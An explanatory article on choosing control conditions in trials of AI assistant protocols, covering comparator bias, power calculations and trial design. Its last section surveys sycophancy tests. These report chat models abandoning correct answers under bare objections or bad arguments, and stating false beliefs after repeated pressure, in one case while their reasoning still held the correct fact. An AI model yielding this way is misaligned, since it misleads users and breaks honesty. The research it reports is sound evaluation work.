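# Strong baselines in evaluations of AI assistants: choosing a control that challenges the user

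## What a control condition does, and why a default chat model can be a weak one

Many people now use chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to think through decisions or revise their own arguments. Researchers try to improve on the ordinary chat window with a *protocol*, a fixed procedure for using AI on a task, such as a structured dialogue, a debate between two models, or a tutor that answers questions with questions. To find out whether a protocol helps, researchers compare it with an alternative. This is called the *control condition* in trials with people, and usually the *baseline* in studies that compare ways of getting answers from models without human participants. The measured benefit is the difference between the two results, so a poor control can make it large even if the protocol isn't good.

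### An invented case

Suppose a team builds a dialogue called "argue with me". A participant writes down whether their town should close its main street to cars, and why. The model replies with the strongest objection it can find, the participant answers, and the model attacks the answer. After four rounds, the participant writes a one-page recommendation. A second group writes the same page with access to the same model in an ordinary chat window, which they may use however they like. Graders who do not know which group wrote a page mark it out of 10 for how well it deals with opposing arguments. The dialogue group averages 6.8 and the chat group 5.9. The team reports that structured argument improves reasoning by 0.9 points.

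The 0.9 may be real, but attributing it to "structured argument" is doubtful because the two groups differed in many ways besides structure.

### The parts of a trial

The mark out of 10 is the *outcome*, or what the trial measures. A careful team chooses it before the trial, because a team that picks from eight outcomes afterwards can often find one that favours its idea.

*Random assignment* means that chance decides each participant's group. If the participants had chosen for themselves, people who enjoy arguing might have picked the dialogue, and they might have written better pages with any tool. The glossary in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment rather than to differences the groups already had.

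The US FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance for companies that test drugs, gives control groups "one major purpose", which is to separate changes caused by the treatment from changes with other causes, such as the natural course of the illness or the expectations of patients and observers. The control group's results estimate what would have happened without the treatment. Randomisation makes the people in the two groups alike on average, but it doesn't make the two conditions alike.

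Some studies have no control. The team could give everyone the dialogue and compare each person's page with one they wrote beforehand. But any improvement might come from practice, from half an hour's thought about the topic, or from regression to the mean (people who do unusually badly once tend to score nearer the average next time). The word "baseline" can also mean this earlier measurement, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns cannot replace a randomised control group.

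With a *passive control*, a second group receives nothing or goes on a waiting list for the treatment. If the team measures both groups on the same schedule, practice and the passage of time affect both, but the groups' expectations still differ. According to *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* (Lutz, Offidani and colleagues, 2022), people on a waiting list do not expect to have improved yet, and this mismatch may exaggerate the treatment's effect. The paper reviews trials of treatment software, and its lead author worked for a maker of such software.

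In an *active control*, the second group also does or receives something plausible. (Drug regulators use the term more narrowly, for a comparison with another real treatment, usually one already known to work.) *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (2026) describes a careful example. The tool it tests, Thought-GPS, shows people markers of their progress on a personal goal while they talk with a model. The control group set goals in the same way, had the same model-guided conversation and received a similar written summary, but saw no markers, and its summary lacked the categories that organised the Thought-GPS version. The researchers chose this over a control group with no conversational AI so they could examine more directly what the added feature contributed.

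A good control activity has to do more than keep people busy. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* discusses two studies in which older adults did brain training while a control group took computer classes on programs such as Microsoft Excel. The studies labelled the classes an "active placebo". The review reclassified them as passive because people may well expect brain training to raise their scores on mental tests, few would expect the same of a spreadsheet course, and nobody had measured the participants' expectations.

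### What a default chat model does in a study

By these definitions, a chat window is an active control. It is demanding in one respect, because both groups have AI. How demanding it is otherwise depends on how the model responds to the user. A *default chat model* is a chat model used as it comes, with no instruction to question or challenge the user.

A plain chat condition can give users very little guidance. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, along with an unnamed "AI Chatbot". They required participants to send it a message and warned that a conversation consisting only of "hi" would count as low effort, but did not otherwise specify how to use it. This suited their purpose because they wanted to study plain chat. When the same chat window serves as the control for a protocol, users have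 to supply any structure themselves.

A default model mostly answers the question it is asked. It seldom raises objections unprompted, and it often accepts the user's framing. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) describes the usual result as one tidy narrative that fits that framing. A participant in the town study who types "give me three reasons to close the main street to cars" gets three reasons. This is helpful, but it does little to improve a page that graders will mark on its handling of opposing arguments.

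A reply can sound balanced and still accept the user's framing, so the acceptance is easy to miss. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes marking instructions for distinguishing replies that challenge the user's premise from those that don't. Advice challenges the premise if it questions the user's beliefs, goals or emotional focus. It leaves the premise alone if it works within the user's outlook to reach their stated goal, for example by giving help with "not caring" to someone who asked for it. Words like "but" and "however" don't count as a challenge on their own.

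A more serious fault is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to favour what the user believes or wants to hear over what is accurate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use the word only for cases where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreement alone does not qualify. A related fault is *premature agreement*, in which the model endorses or adopts the user's position without any new evidence or argument from the user. How often either happens varies with the model and the test. Even without these faults, the chat window in the town study could be a weak control just because the model answered what people asked.

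Developers commonly train chat models on people's choices between alternative answers. If people tend to choose answers that agree with a question's premise, the training signal comes to contain a rule of thumb that "agreement is good". Further training towards that signal can then make agreement more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains this mechanism in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

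Raters' preferences are probably only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the tendency to stages of training that come before people's preferences between answers are used. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that raters' preference for validating answers is weak, and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. For someone designing a control, the cause matters less than the behaviour, which will be present in the trial either way.

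### What else differs between the two groups

In the town study, the dialogue and the chat window differ in readiness to object and in at least six other ways. Each of these other differences could raise marks even if the idea under test had no effect.

| What differs | "Argue with me" group | Chat-window group | How it could raise marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A prompt for every step | "Use it as you like" | People who do not know what to ask get directions |
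| Time | Perhaps 25 minutes before writing | As long as each person chooses | More thought about the topic, with any tool |
| Turns | Four rounds for everyone | Possibly a single question | More exchanges leave more material to draw on |
| Model calls (separate requests to the model) | Several per reply: list objections, pick the best, word it | One per message | Extra computation may improve the text by itself |
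| Novelty | An unfamiliar exercise | A familiar tool | People try harder at something new, for a while |
| Expectations | A title that gives away the aim | No hint of any benefit | People who guess the hypothesis may work towards it |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for trials of this sort, two of which are directly relevant to the table. The first is that conditions should be identical except for access to AI, and that researchers should specify and justify the control. The second is that both groups should use the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group, so that researchers don't mistake a better interface for a better assistant. Both guidelines are written for trials in which only one group has AI. In a test of a protocol, both groups usually have it, so the corresponding rule would be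 that the conditions match in everything except the idea being tested.

Matching is hard even for people who set out to do it. Lutz and colleagues describe a trial of SHUTi, a program that treats insomnia. The control version lacked both the program's core therapy content and its suggested hours for going to bed and getting up. A difference in outcomes between the groups could therefore come from the therapy, the sleep schedule or both, and the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The town study has the same problem, with several differences between its conditions.

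Some of the differences are easy to remove. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) reports a trial of MAIKE, a Socratic tutor that questions students about their essays. The control group used a chatbot that ran on a single tutoring prompt. The researchers called both systems "the chatbot" and did not tell students that two approaches were being compared, which should have evened out expectations. But the control chatbot made one model call per turn, while MAIKE had separate components for identifying the student's arguments, scoring traits of the essay, supplying critical questions and reviewing revisions. This difference may be unavoidable if those components are the invention being tested.

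Other differences are also inherent to the protocol. For example, a four-round dialogue necessarily takes longer than one question. A team can measure and report the extra time, or give the control group the same amount of time with the chat window.

### The strawman comparison

A *strawman comparison* has a control that is weaker than a simple alternative anyone could have used. In the town study, that alternative is a single sentence, such as "challenge my view before you help me". Anyone can type it into a chat window, and a research team can add a similar line to the control model's standing instructions without new software. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* points out that the same model which echoes a user's views can also produce a nuanced, self-critical answer when the prompt asks for one.

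Imagine, then, a third group in the town study, with the ordinary chat window and a model that has this one extra instruction. Call its average mark *x*. The gap that the team reported splits into two parts:

6.8 − 5.9 = (6.8 − *x*) + (*x* − 5.9)

The first bracket is what the dialogue adds once the model already objects. The second is what an objecting model adds to plain chat. If *x* is 6.7, the four-round procedure contributed 0.1 points and a sentence that anyone could have typed contributed 0.8. If *x* is 6.0, the shares are the other way round and the team was largely right. With only two groups, the team sees 0.9 in both cases. (A different question, such as whether the dialogue beats what people do at present, can make plain chat the right control.)

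Medical researchers call this problem *comparator bias*. The James Lind Library's *Controlled trials are for reducing uncertainties* collects examples of trials that were unfair even though every patient got a real drug. Some compared new arthritis drugs with older ones given at too low a dose. Others compared an intravenous drug with an oral one that the body absorbs poorly. The bias can also make a drug look safer than it is. Several newer schizophrenia drugs seemed to have milder side effects when compared with a high fixed dose of an older drug, haloperidol. Random assignment does not fix any of these problems. The FDA guidance recommends considering, in any comparison of two treatments, whether the one that looks less effective was given at too low a dose. A default chat model resembles the underdosed drug because it is able to object to what a user says but does so very little in the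 control condition.

The James Lind Library says that drug trials sometimes contain this bias on purpose, usually to make a new treatment look better. But a strawman comparison can also be unintentional. The team in the invented case may have picked the ordinary chat window because that is what most people use. It may also have spent two months rewriting the prompts for its dialogue and no time on the prompt for the control. This second problem is well known in machine learning. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, notes that baselines can end up weak when researchers do not choose them by the same selection methods as the new model, and that the new model's apparent advantage may then be misleading.

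Researchers also have incentives to use weak baselines. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), which concerns methods for solving the equations of fluid flow, attributes weak baselines partly to a lack of expertise in older methods and partly to low awareness of how much a strong baseline matters. Another cause it gives is that the field rewards novelty and positive results, which makes an article with a weak baseline more likely, other things equal, to get into a prestigious venue. One remedy it proposes is that every article include a separate passage explaining how the researchers chose their baselines and why the comparison is unbiased.

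## Which control answers which question

The ordinary chat window was a poor control for the claim that structured argument improves reasoning, but it would be a good control for the claim that people who already use a chat window would write better pages if they switched to the dialogue. Because a benefit is always relative to some alternative, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template for reporting results, with a blank for whatever the researchers compared the AI with.

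### Three questions and their controls

If a team wants to know whether its protocol beats current practice, the control is that practice, which is a default chat model for some tasks and no AI for others.

If the team wants to know whether the protocol's structure helps, it needs a *challenging control*, which is the same chat model with a fixed, published prompt that tells it to question the user and to concede only for a stated reason. This control should also be *budget-matched*, meaning it gets as many model calls or tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as the protocol. Otherwise the benefit of extra computation could look like a benefit of structure.

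Someone choosing a tool has a harder question to answer, whether the protocol is the best option available. The control for that question is the strongest known alternative, which might be a rival protocol, a human adviser, or the model working alone.

Researchers who test therapies and health programmes face the same choice, and in 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened an expert panel to help settle their disagreements. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) presents the panel's conclusions. The panel distinguished between asking whether a treatment works at all, how well it works against a real alternative, and how or why it works. It concluded that the best comparator for one of these questions is unlikely to be the best for another. For example, at least 15 trials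 have tested whether the eye movements in a therapy called EMDR contribute to its effect. All of them compared the therapy with and without eye movements, because no other comparison would have answered the question.

The panel's terms for describing comparators are useful for AI studies too. A comparator is *relevant* if it is close to what people use in the real world, has *resemblance* if it is similar to the treatment, and is *formidable* if it produces a lot of improvement by itself. Default chat is relevant but only loosely resembles a structured dialogue. A challenging control resembles the dialogue more and is probably more formidable, but it is less relevant. Since no comparator has every desirable quality, the panel advises researchers to decide the purpose of the trial first and then find the comparator that fits it. If that comparator is impossible and nothing similar will do,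 they should reconsider the question, because an easier comparator would not answer it.

### A worked example with four arms

Suppose a team gives each participant one hard question with four possible answers, such as which of four loans costs least over ten years. Chance decides which of four groups, or *arms*, each person joins. The invented results are:

- no AI: 50% answer correctly
- default chat: 54%
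- the same model with a challenging prompt: 63%
- the protocol: 66%

Suppose also that the team matched the last two arms for time and model calls. The protocol's gain over default chat then splits in the same way as the gain in the town study:

66 − 54 = (63 − 54) + (66 − 63), or 12 = 9 + 3

The prompt accounts for 9 of the 12 points and the structure for 3. An employer whose staff now use default chat would gain all 12 by adopting the protocol, but could gain 9 by pasting in a paragraph of text, so the other 3 have to justify the protocol's cost. A researcher's theory about structured dialogue is tested by the 3 points that come from the structure.

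How much of the gain is credited to structure and how much to challenge depends on the order in which the team adds them. If a fifth arm had the protocol's structure but no challenges, and 60% of its participants answered correctly, structure would add 6 points to default chat and challenge would add another 6. If the prompt is added first, structure adds 3 points. Both calculations are correct, but the 3-point figure is more useful when the prompt takes almost no effort to use, because it measures what structure adds for someone who already has the prompt.

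None of the four arms shows whether the protocol is the best option. If the model alone gets 70% of these questions right, a person who only wants the correct answer should ask the model and accept its answer.

The smaller figure is also much more expensive to measure. A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means that they accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. For two arms of equal size with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

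n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and test level. For the protocol against default chat, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.2244 + 0.2484) ÷ 0.12², or about 260 people per arm. For the protocol against the challenging prompt, it gives 7.85 × (0.2244 + 0.2331) ÷ 0.03², or about 4,000 per arm, roughly sixteen times as many because the difference is a quarter as large.

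| What the team wants to know | Arms compared | Difference | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the protocol beat working without AI? | 66% and 50% | 16 points | about 150 |
| Does it beat default chat? | 66% and 54% | 12 points | about 260 |
| Does the challenging prompt beat default chat? | 63% and 54% | 9 points | about 470 |
| Does structure add anything to the prompt? | 66% and 63% | 3 points | about 4,000 |

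*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early studies in a young field set precedents. At that threshold, the required sample sizes rise to about 440 people per arm for the 12-point comparison and about 6,800 for the 3-point comparison.

A team could recruit fewer people by asking each person more than one question. If everyone answers 20 questions, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the number of people needed at the 5% level falls to roughly 40 per arm for the first comparison and 580 per arm for the second. The second comparison still needs about fifteen times as many people as the first.

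If the team runs the 3-point comparison with only 260 people per arm, it has about an 11% chance of detecting the difference. Even if it measured exactly 3 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 points in the prompt's favour to 11 in the protocol's. That result would not show that structure is useless. Freedland and colleagues warn against reading null results this way, and recommend a *noninferiority trial* for anyone who suspects that a simpler option would do as well. Such a trial tests whether the simpler option is worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, and it needs a great many people if the margin is small.

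The panel is generally wary of extra arms and prefers a trial that answers one question well to one that answers several badly. Even a third arm adds expense and can make the results hard to interpret. These are good reasons not to divide 1,000 people equally among the four arms here, but the arms can differ in size. With 4,000 people each in the prompt and protocol arms, a few hundred in each of the other two would be enough to compare them with the protocol.

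### Comparator bias in drug trials

Even a team that has stated its question clearly may choose a comparator that is too easy to beat. Medicine has some of the best figures on how often this happens, because in Germany an outside body, the Federal Joint Committee, names the established treatment that each new drug should be compared with. *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials* (Glaus, Herrle and colleagues, 2026) compares the committee's choices with the trials behind 321 uses of new drugs that the European Medicines Agency approved between 2011 and 2024.

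For 58% of these uses, at least one group of patients took part in a trial with the appropriate comparator. Another 27% had only trials with an inappropriate comparator, and 15% had only trials with no comparison group. The share with an appropriate comparator fell from 78% in 2011–2012 to 39% in 2023–2024. These shares depend on the German committee's choices, and a committee in another country might have named different treatments. The researchers also did not check whether the trials used the comparator correctly, so a trial that gave the right drug at too low a dose would have counted as having an appropriate comparator.

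For 18 of the 649 patient groups, the committee named watchful waiting as the comparator because it was the established practice. A weak comparator can be the right one, and a default chat model may be the right one for evaluating an AI assistant.

A team that tests an AI protocol usually picks its own comparator, which makes a written justification more important. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial plans, calls for a clear rationale for the choice. Reviews of two sets of plans from 2016 found such a rationale in 76% of one set and 83% of the other. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a consensus statement on stroke rehabilitation, adds that researchers should report how closely the control they delivered matched the plan. A control can also be too harsh. An assistant that badgers people could make a protocol look gentle,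 much as high doses of haloperidol made the newer schizophrenia drugs look better. Researchers who study AI debate also disagree over whether the adviser in the baseline should argue for an assigned position or one it has chosen.

### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

In 1967 Schwartz and Lellouch named two purposes a trial can have. An *explanatory* trial tests whether and how a treatment works under carefully controlled conditions. A *pragmatic* trial tests what difference it makes in ordinary practice. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* recounts their example of a drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make a tumour more sensitive to it. In the explanatory version, the control group also waits 30 days for radiotherapy, perhaps on a placebo. In the pragmatic version, the control group has radiotherapy immediately, as it would in a normal hospital.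 If the delay itself does harm, patients who take the drug could do better than the control group in the explanatory trial but worse than the control group in the pragmatic one.

Time works in much the same way in a trial of an AI protocol. If the protocol takes 25 minutes, an explanatory trial also gives the chat group 25 minutes. A pragmatic trial lets people close the chat window when they have what they want, because they would do so at home.

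Whether to match budgets depends on the question. Freedland and colleagues argue that when a new ten-session therapy is compared with an established six-session one, the extra four sessions don't confound the comparison, because the number of sessions is part of each therapy. Stretching the shorter one would produce a treatment that nobody offers. A team that wants to know whether people should switch to its protocol should therefore leave default chat at its usual length and budget, but a team that credits the protocol's structure for any improvement has to match the budgets.

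Few trials are purely of one kind. In an abstract in *The ethics of ‘Trials within Cohorts’ (TwiCs)*, Merrick Zwarenstein describes the two purposes as ends of a spectrum. Researchers can use the PRECIS-2 tool to place a trial on this spectrum by rating nine features of its design from one to five for similarity to usual care.

"What people do now" is also hard to define. *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions* (Turner, Huntley and colleagues, 2024) notes that usual care for one condition can differ between patients, practitioners and clinics, and change over time. Standardising it makes the comparison cleaner but less like everyday practice. Default chat varies at least as much, because users write very different prompts and developers keep replacing the models. This variety can dilute an effect, which is why *What place for pragmatic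 RCTs in intensive care?* stresses that pragmatic trials have to be large. The 260 people per arm in the worked example may therefore be too few.

It is hard to keep AI out of a control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests in chemistry and biology, notes that search engines now have AI built in, so a group with ordinary internet access gets some AI help anyway. Participants may also consult a chatbot at home. Medical researchers have long had a similar problem with patients who obtain treatment outside the trial. *Usual and Unusual Care* (Freedland, Mohr and colleagues, 2011) calls such treatment extrinsic services.

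Some faults in a control are easy to fix once noticed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which people solved fraction problems with an AI sidebar and then had to continue without it. In the first experiment, removing the assistant changed the AI group's screen but not the control group's, so the disruption alone might have hurt performance. In the second, with 667 people, the researchers gave the control group a sidebar too, which showed only the solutions to an earlier test, which everyone had already seen.

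### What participants expect

Participants often have reason to expect less from an active control than from the treatment, as with the computer classes in the brain-training studies. Boot and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* that researchers can credit a treatment with the difference between two groups only if both groups expected the same improvement. In a drug trial, identical pills keep those expectations equal. In most psychological studies, participants know which activity they are doing and form their own ideas about what it will improve.

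The University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies* uses as its main example the claim that action video games sharpen attention and perception. Trials had compared action games with calmer ones, such as Tetris or The Sims. The paper describes two surveys of 200 people each, in which participants watched a short video of an action game or a calmer one, learned about the mental tests from the trials, and judged whether playing that game would improve their scores. They expected more from the action game on exactly those tests where the trials had found larger gains. Expectations may have caused those gains, or people may simply be good at guessing what a game trains, and the trials could not show which explanation was right.

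*Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* found that only 4 of 19 cognitive training studies from 2016 to 2018 had measured participants' expectations.

The evidence is mixed on how much expectations matter when the treatment is an AI tool. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), describing a sham system as adaptive AI raised people's expectations and affected their usability ratings, but did not change how many errors they made on word puzzles. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people with a fake AI system responded faster and performed better, even when the researchers had told them to expect poor results. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, told 28 students that an ordinary computer mouse had AI support. The students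 expected to do better with it, but their speed, accuracy, and workload and usability ratings did not change. A study of that size could easily miss a small effect.

On this evidence, labels reliably change what people predict but only sometimes change what they report or do. A trial that marks answers right or wrong is probably less vulnerable to labels than one that asks people whether the tool helped, but labels can still affect it. In a test of a protocol, both arms usually have AI, so the label "AI" should bias the comparison very little. The larger risk is that the arms differ in novelty and naming, as in the town study.

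Boot and colleagues suggest asking a separate sample of people what they would expect from each condition, then adjusting the conditions until expectations match. Researchers can also tell the control group to expect more benefit than the treatment group, though this involves deception. A challenging control may also help, because people probably expect more benefit from a model that argues back.

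### The case for default chat

The best argument for default chat as a control is that people use it. A school considering replacing its chat window with a new protocol needs to know what would change, and a comparison with default chat measures that directly. The NIH panel likewise considers usual care the typical choice for pragmatic trials of mature treatments, and prefers comparators from real practice to artificial ones unless a trial has to isolate a component or mechanism. Critics of default chat should fully accept it as the control for claims about switching. Their objection applies when a team credits the 12 points to structure. They can add that the school would probably also want to know about the 9 points it could gain for free.

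A second argument is that the alternative, a control tuned to challenge the user, may exist nowhere outside the study. If a researcher spends a month perfecting its prompt, the control becomes a rival protocol, and researchers learn little about ordinary life by comparing two inventions. The panel saw this happen in therapy research, where investigators try to build a control that contains everything except the special ingredient and usually end up with a different treatment.

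The usual reply is that a prompt, unlike a course of therapy, is easy to copy, so once a team publishes it, anyone can use it and the artificial control becomes a real option. Even so, until people adopt the prompt, the 3-point figure describes a choice that they could make but mostly don't. The figure also depends on the particular prompt, since a better one would account for more of the 12 points. A short prompt that an ordinary user might paste in is easier to defend than a long one.

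A badly made challenger can do harm, and this is the most awkward objection for advocates of challenging controls. A model that objects to right and wrong answers alike will talk some people out of right ones, and others will lose patience and stop reading. If such a model lowered accuracy in the worked example from 54% to 50%, the protocol's lead would grow from 12 points to 16, and the team would have done extra work to build a weaker control than default chat.

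Medical researchers long assumed that putting people on a waiting list was equivalent to giving them no treatment. But Freedland and colleagues cite pooled analyses of trials for depression and social anxiety in which people on waiting lists improved less than people who received nothing. They also describe a trial that compared cognitive behavioural therapy with a control course of psychoeducation, in which 87% of the therapy group completed at least 12 sessions, against 73% of the control group. People may abandon a tiresome control chatbot even more readily.

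A team can address this by testing the challenger against default chat, either in a pilot or in the trial itself, and revising it if it does worse. Instructions to challenge the user do not by themselves make a control strong, so the team has to recruit enough people to test whether it is. Detecting the 9-point advantage in the worked example takes about 470 people per arm.

Finally, default chat suits an early trial. Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009), in *The selection and design of control conditions for randomized controlled trials*, observe that results can depend as much on the choice of control as on the treatment. Lutz and colleagues add that less stringent controls produce larger effects, which also complicates reviews that pool many trials. The NIH panel warns that a very strong comparator in the first trial can end work on a promising idea before anyone has refined it, while a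 weak one in a late trial can lead people to adopt something useless. Critics can therefore accept default chat in early trials, provided that the claims are as modest as the control. A team that can recruit only 520 people should compare its protocol with default chat and report any improvement as an improvement over default chat.

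## Tests of how readily chat models agree with the user

A default chat model is a weaker control if it gives way easily to the user, and researchers can measure how easily it does so without recruiting participants. They write the user's side of a conversation in advance, run it many times and count how often the model changes its answer. In the main designs, the scripted user states an opinion before the model answers, objects without giving a reason, offers a wrong argument, or presses a false belief over many turns. The same model may give way in some of these tests but not others.

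### Opinions and bare objections

In an early design by Ethan Perez and colleagues, the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language-processing research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views. When Yang and colleagues ran this test on three small open models, the finished versions matched the user 92% to 94% of the time. Most of the questions are matters of opinion, so a match is not necessarily a mistake. In later tests, the questions have known answers and the user endorses a wrong answer.

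In the second design, the model answers a question and the user replies with something like "Are you sure?", which adds no information about the question. Philippe Laban and colleagues tested ten models on seven tasks this way in 2023, and the models changed 46% of their answers on average. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure.

The two designs do not identify the same models as agreeable. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable in each of 240 short moral stories. After the model gave its verdict, the scripted user either stated the opposite verdict as a fairly confident opinion or mildly questioned the model's verdict without offering another. The table shows how many percentage points each reply added to the share of changed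 verdicts, compared with only asking again.

| Model | Opposite opinion | Mild objection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

For ten of the models, the ranking when users stated opinions had almost no correlation with the ranking when users raised objections (−0.01 on average). Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers in response to either. The two rankings were more similar when models had to reply yes or no.

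Sonnet 4.6 and the later Sonnet 5 have nearly opposite weaknesses, so a team can't assume that an old test result describes its current control. Newer models aren't reliably firmer with users, either. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score barely changed between Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.43) and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview (1.42), although the newer model did far better on reasoning tests.

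Opinions and bare objections also seem to act on different parts of a model. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another, in three small open models. Some early heads carried the user's stated opinion to the point where the model picks its answer. Disabling them removed much of the agreement with little loss of accuracy. The bare objection "Are you sure?" worked through different heads, which suppressed the original answer.

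Small differences in the script can therefore produce misleading results. SycEval, a benchmark from 2025, found that models yielded more to objections that came before their answer than to objections that came after it. But in the milder versions of the test, only the early objection named an alternative answer. Like the town study, SycEval thus compared conditions that differed in more than the thing under test. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that names an answer. Naming an answer raised by 14 to 50 percentage points the share of replies that followed the user, and in three of five tests on small models the effect of timing reversed.

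### Wrong arguments

People in a trial usually give reasons for their views, and some of those reasons are bad. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bad argument would change a model's answer. They first told a model to write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session, they asked the question normally and, if the model got it right, showed it the argument and asked again. The message did not include a statement like "I think you're wrong", so any change came from the argument or from reconsidering, with little social pressure.

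GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its right answers. The rates for the other six models, all open, ranged from 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) to 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B). Longer arguments made little difference on average. When the researchers added a note that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session, the rate rose for every model, reaching 30.4% for GPT-5.1. When models challenged each other, the choice of model being challenged explained 77% of the variation, compared with 12% for the choice of model that wrote the argument. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, which may have made them easier to mislead.

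A control that yields to a bad argument has judged the argument poorly. This is a separate fault from premature agreement as defined earlier, because the user has offered something new. An older experiment suggests that conversation makes this judgement worse. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) gave models the same pair of conflicting answers in two ways, as a user's rebuttal or side by side for the model to judge. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its right answers when faced with the rebuttal and 13.4% in the side-by-side comparison. Averaged over eight models, a full argument for a wrong answer overturned 45% of right answers, while confidently asserting "The answer should be" followed by the wrong option, with no reasons, overturned 76%.

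### Pressure over many turns

A scripted objection ends after a turn or two, but a stubborn user can keep going. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a benchmark that applied pressure over several turns of free conversation. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended it to 25 turns and replaced the fixed script with a second model playing a confident but wrong user. This simulated user reads each reply and chooses its next move from 24 tactics, most of them fallacies, such as appeals to emotion. The conversation stops if the tested model "collapses", meaning it states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

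The researchers used 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model had collapsed by the fifth turn and by the twenty-fifth.

| Model | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
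| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The figures for false facts include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the first answer already lacked the correct fact. But ignorance explains few of the later collapses. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and gave in only at turn 12, while calling agreement a lie in its written reasoning. When DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed over false facts, its reasoning still contained the correct fact 83% of the time, compared with half the time for Sonnet 5.

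The 25-turn rates come from a stress test. Few participants in a trial would press one false claim 24 times and choose tactics to suit each reply, as the simulated user did. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of conversations with this simulated user, but in only 20% with SYCON-Bench's fixed script. Claude Sonnet 5 both played the user and judged the replies, including its own, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. The five-turn rates are closer to what a control might face, since the "argue with me" dialogue in the town study lasted four rounds. A control that passes a test with one objection could still give way within four rounds.

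### Answers that would have changed anyway

Chat models don't always give the same answer twice, so some changes after an objection have nothing to do with the objection. Suppose that a model changes 30 of 100 answers after "I think you're wrong", but changes 12 when someone simply asks for the answer again. The objection is responsible for 18:

effect of the objection = share changed after it − share changed when simply asked again

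Huang and Zhang's test subtracts the rate at which a model changes its answers when the user hasn't objected. It pairs each conversation with a copy that omits the user's objection but keeps everything else the same, including the model's first answer and the request to answer again. On harder arithmetic problems, Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers without an objection. A test without this comparison would have counted those changes as sycophancy. The studies by Tang and Nikeghbal and their colleagues did not subtract such a rate, so their figures probably overstate the effect of pressure somewhat.

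*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examined how 106 models respond when a user seeks agreement with a tag such as "right?". The same models looked mostly resistant under one wording of the neutral question and balanced under another, because any score that subtracts a neutral condition depends on how often models agree in that condition. Teams should therefore publish the agreement rates for both the tagged and neutral questions, as well as the difference.

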